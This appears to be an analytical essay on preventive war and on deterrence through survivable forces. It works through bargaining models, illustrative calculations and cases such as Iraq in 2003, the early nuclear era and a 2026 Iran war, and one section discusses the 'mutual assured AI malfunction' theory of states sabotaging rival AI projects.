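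During the 2026 war, Iran choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which blocked about a fifth of the world's oil supply and set off a global energy crisis. Iran was still disrupting the strait in late August, when *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) described the war as draining American military stocks and political support. *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reported that US intelligence analysts did not expect the strikes to soften Iran's negotiating position and saw the two countries as stuck between peace and war. Trump has said that higher fuel prices are worth paying to prevent a nuclear-armed Iran, the same attitude Fuhrmann and Kreps found in their historical cases.

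### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A state that fears a rival's AI programme could also consider attacking it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states will sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and that the expectation of sabotage can stop states from making such a bid. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. By superintelligence they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their argument has these steps:

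1. A state that alone built and controlled superintelligence could gain a "strategic monopoly" on power and leave its rivals subject to its will.
2. A state that lost control of superintelligence would endanger every other state as well as itself.
3. Rivals would see a threat to their survival in both cases, so they would try to disable the project before it was complete.
4. They could do so relatively easily, by means that range from covert interference to physical attacks on data centres.
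5. Because every state can foresee this response, none dares to make an open grab for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They think it could be stable, but only if states maintain it. They recommend that states communicate clearly the steps by which they would escalate, be more transparent about data centres, and build AI infrastructure far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

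The second step adds a motive missing from the bargaining model, which is the fear of an accident. A rival that found a way to bind itself could remove the fear of how it would use its power, but it could still cause an accident.

MAIM is a theory of deterrence, and deterrence succeeds when nobody attacks. But the threat is believable only if an attack would achieve enough to be worth carrying out, so the quantities that matter for a strike on a reactor also matter here.

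### How much delay an attack on AI could buy

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable computers can run it. Unlike Iran's uranium, which is a physical stock that somebody has to move and guard, weights can be in several places at once. Destroying a data centre does not destroy copies stored elsewhere or erase what the researchers have learned. An attack could slow work on the next model, but it would be unlikely to take away a capability that the rival already has.

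Computing power is much harder to replace than model weights or know-how. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the strategic importance of advanced AI chips to that of uranium. A state that lost a large share of its chips and could not quickly buy or make more might fall well behind. A state with spare computing capacity or its own chip factories would recover sooner. An assessor should therefore estimate the delay from how long the target would need to replace its computing power, and treat the weights and know-how as likely to survive.

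A delay could be worth more in an AI race than in the running example, where an attack only postpones the shift. If the attacker has its own AI programme, it might use the time to catch up, and then the feared shift might never happen. But the rival could retaliate against the attacker's data centres, which would cancel much of the gain. This is why the theory is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

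The number of targets is a further difficulty. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) do not find MAIM's threat credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr restates their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

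If one project were far ahead and trained its models at a few large sites, an attacker might need to damage only those. An attack would achieve less as computing power spread out and the target prepared. Mazarr recommends that the United States disperse and conceal parts of its AI infrastructure, harden and defend them, and build in spare capacity. Each of these measures would reduce an attacker's chance of success or shorten the delay an attack could cause.

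### Red lines and nuclear retaliation

An attacker also has to know when to act. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which that progress becomes dangerous. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. If he is right, there will be no single moment when waiting becomes clearly worse than attacking. Sudden progress might create such a moment, but the rival could pass it before anyone notices. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence first might be able to prevent the attack.

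Nobody can measure how close an AI programme is to giving its owner a decisive advantage as well as inspectors could measure Iran's nuclear programme. Iran's programme used a material that could be weighed, and international inspectors spent years measuring it. Even so, governments disagreed about how close Iran was to a bomb and how far the strikes had set it back.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was more sympathetic to the idea but also argued that it needed changes, including clearer red lines, to meet the conditions for deterrence.

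The damage from retaliation is the largest difference from the historical cases, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, whereas Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on countries without them. In the running example, suppose a strike carried a 5 percent chance of a war in which the declining state permanently lost all of the 44 a year it would otherwise keep after the shift. If the state gives each year 1 percent less weight than the year before, the expected loss from that risk alone is 220. To make up for it, the strike would have to delay the shift by an expected seven years or so. With a 1 percent chance of such a war, the expected delay would still have to be well over a year.

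Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr worry most that if both sides were constantly ready to attack, each would watch the other's AI programme for signs of a breakthrough, and a misreading could start a war. They warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, because it rests on each side's ability to strike first, whereas nuclear peace in the Cold War rested on second-strike capability.

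Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They compare MAIM to nuclear deterrence only loosely, so a difference between the two does not by itself defeat their argument. They think rivals would most want to stop the automation of AI research, in which AI systems improve their successors with little human help. They also argue that a threat can deter even if the red line is not perfectly sharp and the attack is not certain to work.

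The reply is stronger for covert sabotage than for open strikes. If an act of sabotage had an expected cost of only 2 in the running example, it would be worthwhile if it delayed the rival's programme by a little over three weeks. The attacker would not need to know exactly how advanced the rival was, or to stop the programme for good. But a series of short delays requires repeated sabotage, and each act gives the victim another reason to harden its systems and another chance to identify the attacker. The victim might then retaliate openly, so the expected cost of a covert campaign has to include the risk that it leads to the war both sides were trying to avoid.

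## Comparing the cost of survivability with the cost of attack

An attack may fail, provoke retaliation or gain only a short delay, but a state may still choose it if every other way of staying safe looks worse. Survivability measures cost money, often for as long as the rival stays dangerous. A declining state therefore has to compare what it would lose by attacking now with what it would spend each year to stay safe beside a stronger rival.

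### When deterrence costs more than war

Many bargaining models of war include the cost of fighting but assume that peace costs nothing. Powell objects that a state may have to keep paying for large forces to deter its rival. If it attacked and won, it could spend that money on something else, so it might start a war even if no power shift is under way and deterrence would have worked.

President Eisenhower considered this possibility in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He told his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the United States could deter an attack by staying ready to inflict greater losses than it would suffer. But he worried that paying for this indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". In that case, he wrote, the country would have to consider whether it had a duty to start a war at the best available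 moment.

Suppose that the two states disputing the territory, which yields 100 a year, are equally strong and will remain so, and that each spends 15 a year on arms. If they split the territory evenly, each has 35 a year left after paying for its forces. A war would permanently cut the yield to 80, but the winner would keep all of it and no longer need the arms. Each state can expect 40 a year from fighting, so both prefer war.

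Powell's general condition also allows for an advantage in attacking. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of their combined resources that the two states spend on arms, and d the share that a war destroys. Let f be the difference between a state's chance of winning if it arms for war and attacks, and its chance if the other state does so. If both states are very patient, at least one of them prefers war when

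d < m₁ + m₂ + (1 − d)f.

In the example, f is zero, and war becomes attractive once the two states together spend more than 20 a year. If f were 0.1, the threshold would fall to 12. But a heavy arms burden does not automatically lead to war. Powell's *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993) sets out conditions under which two states keep arming and neither attacks.

Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, calls this situation "costly peace" and extends the idea from arming to sanctions and to tribute, which discourages the state that pays it from producing. If the costs of peace exceed those of war, no peaceful division can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting. Coe also concludes that a power shift that blocks a bargain will lead to war only if the other measures against it are ineffective or cost more than war does. Models in which states can only bargain or fight will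 therefore predict too many wars.

Coe's main case is the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States contained Iraq with sanctions, weapons inspections, no-fly zones and forces stationed nearby. American leaders had to compare this continuing expense with a war, as they would with hedging. Containment differs from hedging as the term is used here because it was aimed at Iraq's weapons programmes. Coe argues that it worked. In 2002, US intelligence agencies thought Iraq was still five to seven years away from a nuclear weapon.

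But the cost of containment was rising. The sanctions impoverished Iraqis and lost support abroad. France, Russia and China gained from trade that American firms had to forgo, and US troops in the region were exposed to terrorist attack. Meanwhile, the expected cost of a war fell as Iraq's army decayed and American forces improved. The Bush administration first tried to make containment sustainable with narrower "smart sanctions", but twice failed to get them through the UN Security Council. Earlier efforts to get Iraqis to overthrow Saddam Hussein had also failed.

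The estimates Coe cites do not show whether war looked cheaper than containment. One study, using only information available before the invasion, put the cost of continued containment at $300 billion to $700 billion and the cost of a war at $100 billion to $870 billion. Another put the cost of a war at $100 billion to $2 trillion. Neither included diplomatic and political harm. Coe reasonably concludes that the beliefs of those in power mattered most, but ranges this wide would have been consistent with either decision. The United States was also containing a smaller threat than it thought, because Iraq had set its weapons programmes aside to get the sanctions lifted. An assessor therefore needs to know what leaders believe deterrence and war would cost, as well as the actual costs.

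Spending on deterrence can also make a state more dangerous to its rival. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that repeatedly decide how much to arm and whether to attack. When one state arms to deter the other, it has less left to enjoy in peace, so peace becomes less attractive compared with war. The other state must then arm more to deter it, which makes peace less attractive to that state too. This can happen even if neither misunderstands the other's intentions. The two can limit the waste by agreeing to arm less, but only if each keeps enough forces to make an attack unattractive.

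The type of protection a state buys matters as much as the amount. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) find that states do best when defence has a large advantage, because attacking is difficult and small forces are enough to deter it. In their model, states do worst when offence has a middling advantage. A hedge that makes attack harder for everyone can reduce the cost of peace, whereas new offensive forces may deter a rival but also force it to spend more.

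### What survivability measures change

Survivability measures limit what a rival can gain by threatening a later war, because they keep such a war damaging to the rival even if it would almost certainly win. They can do this without stopping the rival from becoming stronger.

To see the effect, suppose that the two states in the running example both have nuclear weapons. The new figures are illustrative, and all of them are shares of what is at stake. The two states are equally strong today, and a war would destroy 0.6 of the stakes. The rising state is developing forces that could disarm its rival before it could retaliate. The declining state can expect the following:

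1. If it attacks now, it has an even chance of winning the 0.4 that would survive the war. That is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.
2. If it waits without a hedge, the rival will later win with a chance of 0.95 in a war that destroys only 0.05. The rival can then expect 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, from fighting and will not settle for less. That leaves about 0.10 for the declining state.
3. If it waits and its retaliatory forces survive, the rival still wins with a chance of 0.95, but the war again destroys 0.6. The rival can expect only 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 from fighting. That leaves 0.62 for the declining state, before it pays for the hedge.

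Without a hedge, attacking is better than waiting because its payoff is 0.20 rather than 0.10. A hedge that is certain to work raises the payoff from waiting to 0.62 before subtracting the hedge's cost, so waiting is better if the hedge costs less than 0.42.

The hedge has reduced the value of victory to the rival, while the declining state's chance of winning remains only 0.05 in both later wars. The rival's own losses are therefore the ones that matter. Shelters that only save the declining state's citizens may be worth building for other reasons, but they do not reduce what the rival could gain from a war.

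In this example, the declining state has a reason to attack only because its rival would come to expect both to win a war and to lose little in it. If the rival's chance of winning rose to 0.95 but war stayed as destructive as it is today, the declining state could keep 0.62. If war came to do little damage but the odds stayed even, it could keep about 0.52. Both are much better than the 0.2 it could expect from attacking, so a hedge has to prevent only one of the two changes.

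The hedge does not have to preserve all of today's destructive power either. If it costs 0.05, it is better than attacking as long as a later war would destroy at least a little over 0.21 of the stakes, about a third of what a war would destroy now, so a small force that the rival cannot find may be enough.

The rival also has a reason to want the hedge to be affordable, because it would expect 0.2 from a war today but 0.38 after the shift if the declining state hedges and stays at peace. If the hedge cost 0.5, the declining state would prefer to attack, but the rival would gain enough from peace that it could make up the difference with concessions before the shift. The two states' combined payoff would be lower than in a war only if the hedge cost more than 0.6.

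### How likely the hedge has to be to work

No state can be sure that its forces would survive an attack. Let A be the value of attacking now, U the value of waiting unprotected and H the value of waiting with a hedge that works. If the hedge costs h and has a chance w of working, it is better than attacking when

w > (A + h − U) / (H − U).

In the example, with a cost of 0.05, this is about 0.15 divided by 0.52. The hedge therefore needs only about a 29 percent chance of working. The threshold rises with the cost:

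| Yearly cost of the hedge (share of the stakes) | Chance of working needed to beat an attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 29% |
| 0.10 | 39% |
| 0.20 | 58% |
| 0.30 | 77% |
| 0.42 | 100% |

The threshold is low because attacking is worth only 0.2. A modest chance of keeping 0.62 makes up for the risk of ending with almost nothing, so a hedge can be the better choice even if it would probably fail.

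The same figure applies if the rival does not know whether a disarming strike would work. A rival that sees a 29 percent chance of full retaliation expects less from a war and has to lower its demands. In that case the rival's own estimate of the chance is what matters, so forces that would survive a strike give no protection against a rival that is wrongly certain it can destroy them.

A cost of 0.05 is substantial because it means paying 5 percent of the yearly value of everything in dispute, every year the danger lasts. For a state that gives each year 1 percent less weight than the year before, this equals a single payment of five times that yearly value. An assessor with a budget figure for a hedge still has to convert it into a share of the value in dispute.

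A state may also build a hedge and attack anyway. At a cost of 0.05, a hedge is better than doing nothing if it has more than about a 10 percent chance of working, but between 10 and 29 percent, attacking is better than both. The start of construction is therefore weak evidence that a state has decided against war. Whether its leaders expect the hedge to work and to be ready before the shift is better evidence.

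### When the assumptions fail

The example assumes that the declining state is very patient, that it makes the offers in later bargaining, and that a war now would settle the matter permanently. It also assumes that a war today would be very destructive and that a successful hedge would fully preserve that destructiveness. The table shows the effect of changing some of these assumptions one at a time.

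| Assumption | Attack now | Wait without a hedge | Wait with a working hedge | Highest acceptable cost | Chance needed at a cost of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 29% |
| Even chance that a victory now does not last | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 12% |
| War today destroys only 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 67% |
| Later war destroys only 0.3 if the hedge works | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 64% |
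| The states split the saving from peace evenly | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 72% |
| The rising state takes the whole saving | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | none | none is enough |

Hedging is more attractive when an attack might not settle the dispute. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2006) criticises the standard theory of preventive war for not explaining how fighting would solve the commitment problem. It models war as a series of battles, with opportunities to negotiate throughout. If a settlement leaves the rival able to recover, the winner may face the same threat again with fewer resources. In the example, an even chance of this nearly halves the value of attacking.

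A less destructive war has the opposite effect. If a war now would destroy only 0.2 of the stakes, perhaps because the declining state could disarm its rival today, attacking would be worth 0.4 and a hedge would need a 67 percent chance of working. The most dangerous declining state may therefore be one that can still disarm its rival but will soon lose that ability.

The assumption about bargaining matters most. If the rising state dictates terms, the declining state gets only what it could expect from a war it would almost certainly lose. A working hedge lowers that payoff further, to 0.02. Even a hedge that costs 0.05 and is certain to work is better than attacking only if the declining state can keep at least 38 percent of the saving.

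Forces that survive an attack are of little use to a government that would give in to any demand to avoid using them. A secure ability to retaliate should make it easier to refuse, because the rival would also suffer terribly if talks broke down, but the model doesn't guarantee that leaders will refuse. An assessor should look at how the two governments have behaved in past crises, especially which one usually backed down.

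An impatient state may put off an attack while the shift is still years away, but just before it, the state will again compare 0.2 with 0.10. Impatience also makes hedging less attractive, because most of the benefit comes after the shift.

### Choosing between kinds of measure

Survivability measures differ in how much they cost, how quickly a state can deploy them and how long they stay effective. The rankings below are rough because much depends on what a state already owns. A country with missile submarines in port can send more of them to sea within weeks, while a country without any may need decades to build and deploy them.

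| Measure | Cost | Building time | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher readiness, such as more bombers on alert or more submarines at sea | Low at first, rising as crews and equipment wear out | Days to months | Only while the state keeps it up |
| Concealment, such as decoys and mobile launchers that keep moving | Low to moderate | Months to a few years | Until the rival's sensors improve |
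| Backup communications and command posts | Moderate | Months to several years | Long, with regular testing and renewal |
| Dispersal over more bases | Moderate, with continuing upkeep | A few years | Until the rival has enough weapons to hit every base |
| Hardening, such as silos and tunnels | High to build, lower to maintain | Several years | Until the rival's weapons become accurate or powerful enough |
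| Extra delivery routes, such as a new class of submarine | Highest | Often a decade or more | Decades, if a single breakthrough cannot defeat every route |

Measures that a state can take quickly rarely last. A state that expects the shift soon may have to raise readiness first and keep it high until slower projects are complete. The rising cost of readiness matters less when the state needs high readiness only for that period. But if the projects are late, the state may have to keep exhausted crews on alert for years.

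How long a measure lasts also affects its annual cost. Suppose a tunnel system costs 0.5 to build and 0.01 a year to maintain, and it protects missiles for twenty years. Without discounting, the system costs 0.035 a year. Decoys that cost only 0.1 but fool the rival for just two years cost 0.05 a year, because the state has to keep inventing new ones. The tunnels are cheaper per year despite costing much more to build, unless the rival is likely to soon learn how to destroy them.

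Communications deserve more attention than their share of the budget suggests. Missiles that survive an attack are useless if nobody can order their launch, so a rival may find it easier to cut off the leadership than to destroy every launcher. A government can reduce this risk cheaply by letting officers in the field launch without a new order. That keeps retaliation possible but makes an unauthorised or mistaken launch more likely. The cost of the hedge should include the expected damage from such a launch.

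Buying several measures helps most when they would fail for different reasons. Suppose two measures each cost 0.05 and each have a 30 percent chance of preserving retaliation, just above the 29 percent threshold for either one alone. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 51 percent, well above the 39 percent required at a combined cost of 0.10. But if the same breakthrough would defeat both, the chance stays at 30 percent, and buying both is worse than attacking. Better satellites might defeat both mobile launchers and camouflaged bases, whereas defeating submarines and hardened silos would probably take different breakthroughs.

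In the example, each percentage point added to the chance that retaliation survives is worth about 0.005, so a further measure that costs 0.01 is worthwhile if it adds about two points or more. A state whose forces are already very likely to survive will find few such measures left, but a vulnerable state can often find several. Some of the cheapest may fix obvious weaknesses, such as bombers parked close together at a single base.

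### What retaliation does not protect

The example treats everything at stake as a single sum and assumes that a surviving nuclear force protects all of it. But a threat of nuclear retaliation is most believable when the state's own survival is in danger, and much less so over smaller losses, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return.

A state's commitments to defend its allies are the hardest of its military commitments to make credible. A rival might doubt that a declining state would sacrifice its own cities in response to an attack on an ally, and the ally might doubt it too. Burying missiles deeper ensures that the state could retaliate, but does little to remove the doubt about whether it would.

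Disputed territory poses a similar problem, made worse because a rival can advance in small steps. It could occupy an uninhabited island, then build a base there, then close the surrounding waters. No single step would justify a nuclear war, but together they could take away most of what the declining state hoped to keep. Local forces that can resist each step offer better protection, but their cost adds to that of the nuclear hedge.

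The United States fought a partly preventive war against Iraq in 2003, even though it had about as secure a second-strike capability as any state has ever had. Iraq could not have destroyed the American nuclear force, even with a few bombs of its own. But according to Coe, the two countries were in dispute over influence on neighbouring states, control of the region's oil and Iraq's relations with terrorist groups, and both governments expected a nuclear-armed Iraq to win more concessions.

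The 29 percent threshold can account for these limits. In the example, the chance that the hedge works, multiplied by the share of the stakes it protects, has to exceed 0.29. If retaliation protects only half of what leaders care about, a hedge that costs 0.05 needs about a 58 percent chance of working. If it protects less than 29 percent, the state would do better to attack, even if the hedge were certain to work. An assessor should therefore list what leaders fear losing before asking whether their missiles would survive. Nuclear forces are a good hedge for a government that mainly fears invasion or destruction, but not for one that mainly fears losing its allies or influence.

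Retaliation is even less able to protect a state's economic position. No government can credibly threaten nuclear war because a rival's companies are taking its markets or other countries have begun to trade in the rival's currency. Economic decline also makes the hedge harder to afford. The submarines and tunnels cost as much as before, but they take a larger share of a shrinking income, so peace gradually becomes more expensive in the way that worried Eisenhower.

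## Allowing for uncertainty about the speed and size of the shift

The comparison of hedging with attacking has so far assumed that the declining state knows its rival will overtake it, by how much, and when. No government knows all that. It faces four separate unknowns:

- Whether the shift will come. The rival's programme may fail, or may not exist.
- How large it will be. A new weapon may decide wars or only slightly improve the rival's odds.
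- When it will come. A hedge takes time to build, so an early shift may arrive before the hedge is ready.
- Whether the declining state can see it coming. A state that expects clear warning can put off its decision more safely than one that does not.

Doubt about whether the shift will come is a reason not to attack, but fear of getting no warning of it can be a reason to attack early.

### How sure a state has to be

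In the nuclear example, attacking now is worth 0.2 to the declining state. Waiting without a hedge is worth about 0.10 (0.0975 before rounding) if the shift comes. If it never comes, the two states stay equally strong and war stays as destructive as it is today. The rival could then expect only 0.2 from fighting, and the declining state would keep 0.8. If q is the probability of the shift, an unhedged state prefers to attack when

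0.0975q + 0.8(1 − q) < 0.2.

This is true when q is above about 0.85, so even a state with no protection should attack only if it is more than about 85 percent sure of the shift. The threshold is so high because attacking when no shift was coming loses 0.6, while waiting when the shift does come loses only about 0.10 compared with attacking.

Doubt about the size of the shift works in the same way. Suppose the full shift and a shift half as large are equally likely, and the smaller shift would leave the declining state with about 0.45. Waiting is then worth about 0.27 on average, so the state should not attack, although it would attack if it planned only for the worst case.

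The threshold depends heavily on the other assumptions:

| Assumption | Attack now | Wait, no shift | Wait, shift comes | How sure the state must be to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 85% |
| Even chance that a victory now does not last | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 98% |
| The states split the saving from peace evenly | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 70% |
| War today destroys only 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 40% |
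| The rising state takes the whole saving | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | any chance is enough |

A state that expects a war to do little damage may attack on a suspicion that it thinks is probably wrong. Estimates of how destructive leaders expect a war to be can therefore matter as much as intelligence on the rival's programme.

Bas and Schub's *Peaceful Uncertainty* (2017) argues that standard models predict too many wars because they assume states know how power will shift. In practice, states have to estimate future shifts from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities. When Bas and Schub add these estimates to a model of war, commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer of them. They conclude that a sudden advantage for one side is less dangerous than earlier theories suggest, and their tests on power shifts and wars between states support this.

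The territorial example shows one way this could happen. In that example, war destroys a fifth of the stakes and a shift must exceed 0.25 to block a bargain. Suppose a state's chance of winning suddenly jumps from 0.5 to 0.8. If it knew the whole gain would soon disappear, it would expect a fall of 0.3 and attack while it was ahead. If it expected to keep half the gain, it would foresee a fall of only 0.15, and a bargain would be possible. This is reassuring about ordinary changes in armies and economies, but less so about a secret weapons programme, because past figures are a poor guide to a capability the rival has never had.

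### Hidden programmes and the invasion of Iraq

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), argue that shifts large and fast enough to threaten war almost always come from a state's decision to build new military power, and rarely from uneven economic growth. Political Violence at a Glance gives the example of Japan and Germany, whose economies grew rapidly relative to America's in the 1980s. Neither built a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and the United States never treated their growth as a security threat. Iran was not gaining on the United States economically, but a nuclear weapon would have transformed its position.

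If shifts come from decisions, the threat of attack can influence those decisions. The argument runs as follows:

1. A major military investment, such as a nuclear programme, takes years to produce a usable weapon.
2. If a stronger state can see the investment, it can attack before the weapon is ready.
3. The weaker state expects this and does not invest, so there is no shift and no reason for war.
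4. If the weaker state can hide the investment, it may take the risk.
5. The stronger state knows that the investment could be hidden, so it may attack on suspicion, even if the weaker state has invested nothing.

On this account, preventive war requires uncertainty. The argument also requires a believable threat, because the rival can build the new weapon in full view if the stronger state would rather live with it than fight. Krainin's work on slow shifts points to another limit. A long economic decline can also lead to war, and no single decision by the rival causes such a decline.

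Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Bush administration believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme, but he did not. His denials could not prove that he had none, because a government with a secret programme would have denied it too. The United States therefore fought a preventive war against a state that was not rising. American leaders also expected to beat Iraq quickly, and a state that expects an easy war needs less certainty before it attacks.

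The political scientist David Lake objected that there was little uncertainty to explain. In remarks quoted by Political Violence at a Glance, he says everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. If so, the Iraq war fits the model less well. But secrecy still matters to the explanation, since officials could hardly have been so wrong about a programme that was open to view. An assessor should find out whether leaders are more likely to be unsure or wrongly certain, because leaders who are 60 percent sure may change their minds given new evidence, while those who are certain may explain it away.

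Inspection can reduce this uncertainty, but a refusal to allow it is hard to interpret. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) model a state that tries to stop an enemy from getting a bomb. The state can ask the enemy to open its facilities, or strike if its imperfect intelligence indicates that a bomb exists or is imminent. Only the enemy knows how much inspection would harm it, and an enemy with no bomb may refuse because it has other secrets to protect. Saddam Hussein, for example, did not want Iran to learn how weak Iraq had become.

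Political Violence at a Glance is reassuring about China. China crossed the nuclear threshold in 1964 and cannot cross it again. A Chinese navy able to project power worldwide would take decades to build and would be easy to see, so the United States could respond long before it was complete. This reassurance would not apply to a military capability that grew quickly inside ordinary-looking data centres.

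### Watching until a programme seems close

A state may know that its rival has a programme but not how far it has progressed. Bas and Coe (2012) model this problem in *Arms Diffusion and War* by having a new military technology reach the rival at a random time. Each year of peace spares the declining state the losses of war but carries some risk that the rival will get the technology that year.

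Let λ be the chance that the shift comes in the next year and δ the weight that the state gives to each year compared with the one before. Let F be the permanent yearly loss if the shift comes before the state attacks, and G what the state gains from one more year of peace. Simplified, Bas and Coe's condition for an attack is

λ × δ/(1 − δ) × F > G.

In the nuclear example without a hedge, F, the difference between attacking in time and being too late, is about 0.10. G is 0.6, because the state keeps 0.8 in a year of peace but could expect 0.2 from war. Suppose the state is sure that the shift will come eventually. If it gives each year 1 percent less weight than the year before, it should attack once the chance of a shift in the coming year exceeds about 6 percent. If it gives each year 5 percent less weight, the threshold is about 31 percent. The chance usually rises as a programme advances,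 so the same state may tolerate a programme for years and then attack it.

Bas and Coe apply this to the American nuclear monopoly. In June 1946 President Truman wrote himself a note that began "Get plenty of Atomic Bombs on hand—drop one on Stalin". But he did not attack, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later. Historians usually attribute his restraint to the military toll of a war or to moral objections to killing millions of civilians. Bas and Coe add that American leaders thought they had more time than they did. US intelligence agencies generally thought a Soviet test would most likely come by 1953, with a low chance of one in 1951 or 1952. Analysts knew very little about the Soviet programme and did not know how deeply Soviet spies had penetrated the American one. Some wrongly believed that the United States had cornered the market in the necessary material.

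The timing of American rearmament fits this explanation. After the Soviet test and the outbreak of the Korean War, the United States needed only two years to build up the forces it had lacked. It could have done so in 1946–48 if it had thought the danger was close. But Bas and Coe acknowledge that their model cannot show whether the mistaken forecast was necessary to keep the peace. American leaders might have refused to attack even if they had known the date of the test.

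Secrecy had opposite effects in the two cases. The United States attacked Iraq partly because it could not verify that Iraq had no weapons programme. It knew that the Soviet programme existed but could not see how close it was to success, so it was never clear that waiting was unsafe. A rival without a programme therefore gains from openness, while one known to be building a weapon gains from hiding its progress. Assurances without evidence help neither, because both kinds of rival would give them. Full inspections can calm a worried state if they show slow progress, but they make an attack more likely if they show that the weapon is nearly complete.

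Bas and Coe developed the idea further in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). In their model, a state observes a rival's progress towards nuclear weapons imperfectly. Unless the two reach a deal, the state waits to attack until the rival's success seems imminent. Much then depends on chance, since the rival may succeed earlier than expected, or the state may attack a programme that was not close to success. Bas and Coe find that a programme's progress, and intelligence estimates of it, explain most of the course and outcome of such confrontations. An assessor should therefore track when leaders expect the rival to succeed, because the danger of attack rises when that date suddenly moves closer.

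Better monitoring may not reduce the danger. Bas and Coe find that policies meant to slow nuclear programmes or observe them more closely can encourage a state to start one. This could happen if the observer becomes confident that it will see the final step and so tolerates the earlier ones. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, the effect can differ between potential proliferators, so a government has to judge each policy case by case.

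Openness can also have mixed effects in a race for a technology that is dangerous in itself, such as advanced AI. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that choose how much speed to give up for safety. They compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut back sharply on safety to win if they learn that they are close. Public knowledge of both states' capabilities makes a disaster less likely overall, except when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. The risk in this model is an accident, not a preventive attack, but fear of an accident is one of the motives for attack in the theory of mutual assured AI malfunction.

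States can also be unsure what the next important technology will be. Bas and Coe expect this to favour peace, because most new technologies change the military balance only slightly. The danger rises once states have seen a technology elsewhere and know what it can do. Their example is the Six-Day War of 1967, when both Israel and Egypt had nuclear programmes and understood what a bomb would mean. Israel's attack is the standard example of preemption, but on one disputed reading of the evidence, Israel attacked partly because it feared that Egypt was about to launch a preventive strike on the Israeli reactor at Dimona.

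### Why leaders put off costly action

Leaders who care mainly about the next few years will wait longer than the strategic position alone would suggest. David Edelstein, whose book *Over the Horizon* (2017) examines rising great powers, was struck by how often they and declining powers had cooperated. In an interview for Georgetown College's *Summer Reading* (2018), he says that cooperation was especially common early in a power shift. He attributes this to leaders' time horizons, since confronting a rising power means accepting losses now, whereas the danger from it is distant and uncertain.

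Britain and Germany in the 1920s illustrate this. In a summary published by Zeringue (2017), Edelstein writes that British leaders concentrated on immediate economic problems and put off constraining Germany. The German foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, understood that early aggression would undermine Germany's long-term aims, so he reassured other governments, and they eased the pressure of the Treaty of Versailles. Edelstein does not think it matters much whether Stresemann was sincere, because either way a rising state can benefit by keeping its rivals' attention on the short term.

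Albert Wolf's Modern War Institute review, *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, praises the book but criticises it for not explaining how to measure a leader's time horizon. Without such a measure, it is easy to conclude that a state's leaders were short-sighted just because it did not attack. Edelstein also leaves open whether time horizons belong to states or to individual leaders. If they belong to leaders, an election or a coup could suddenly change a state's willingness to wait.

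A government absorbed in this year's problems may put off hedging as well as attacking. If it doesn't pay for the tunnels and submarines it will need in a decade, it will be unprotected just before the shift, when the case for attacking is strongest. Peaceful early years are therefore less reassuring if the declining state has not used them to make itself safer.

### Whether the hedge will be ready in time

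Suppose that the hedge in the nuclear example takes three years to build, costs 0.05 and is certain to work once it is complete. The shift is certain to come, but it is equally likely to arrive in any month, however long the state has already waited. If the average wait is T years, the chance that the hedge is ready first is

e^(−3/T),

where e is about 2.718. With an average wait of ten years, the chance is 0.74. With an average of two years, it is 0.22, which is below the 29 percent needed for hedging to beat an attack.

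The last column of the table allows for doubt about whether the shift will come at all:

| Average wait if the shift comes | Chance the hedge is ready first | Value of hedging if the shift is certain | Value of hedging if the shift is an even bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| 5 years | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 3 years | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 2 years | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
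| 1 year | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.41 |

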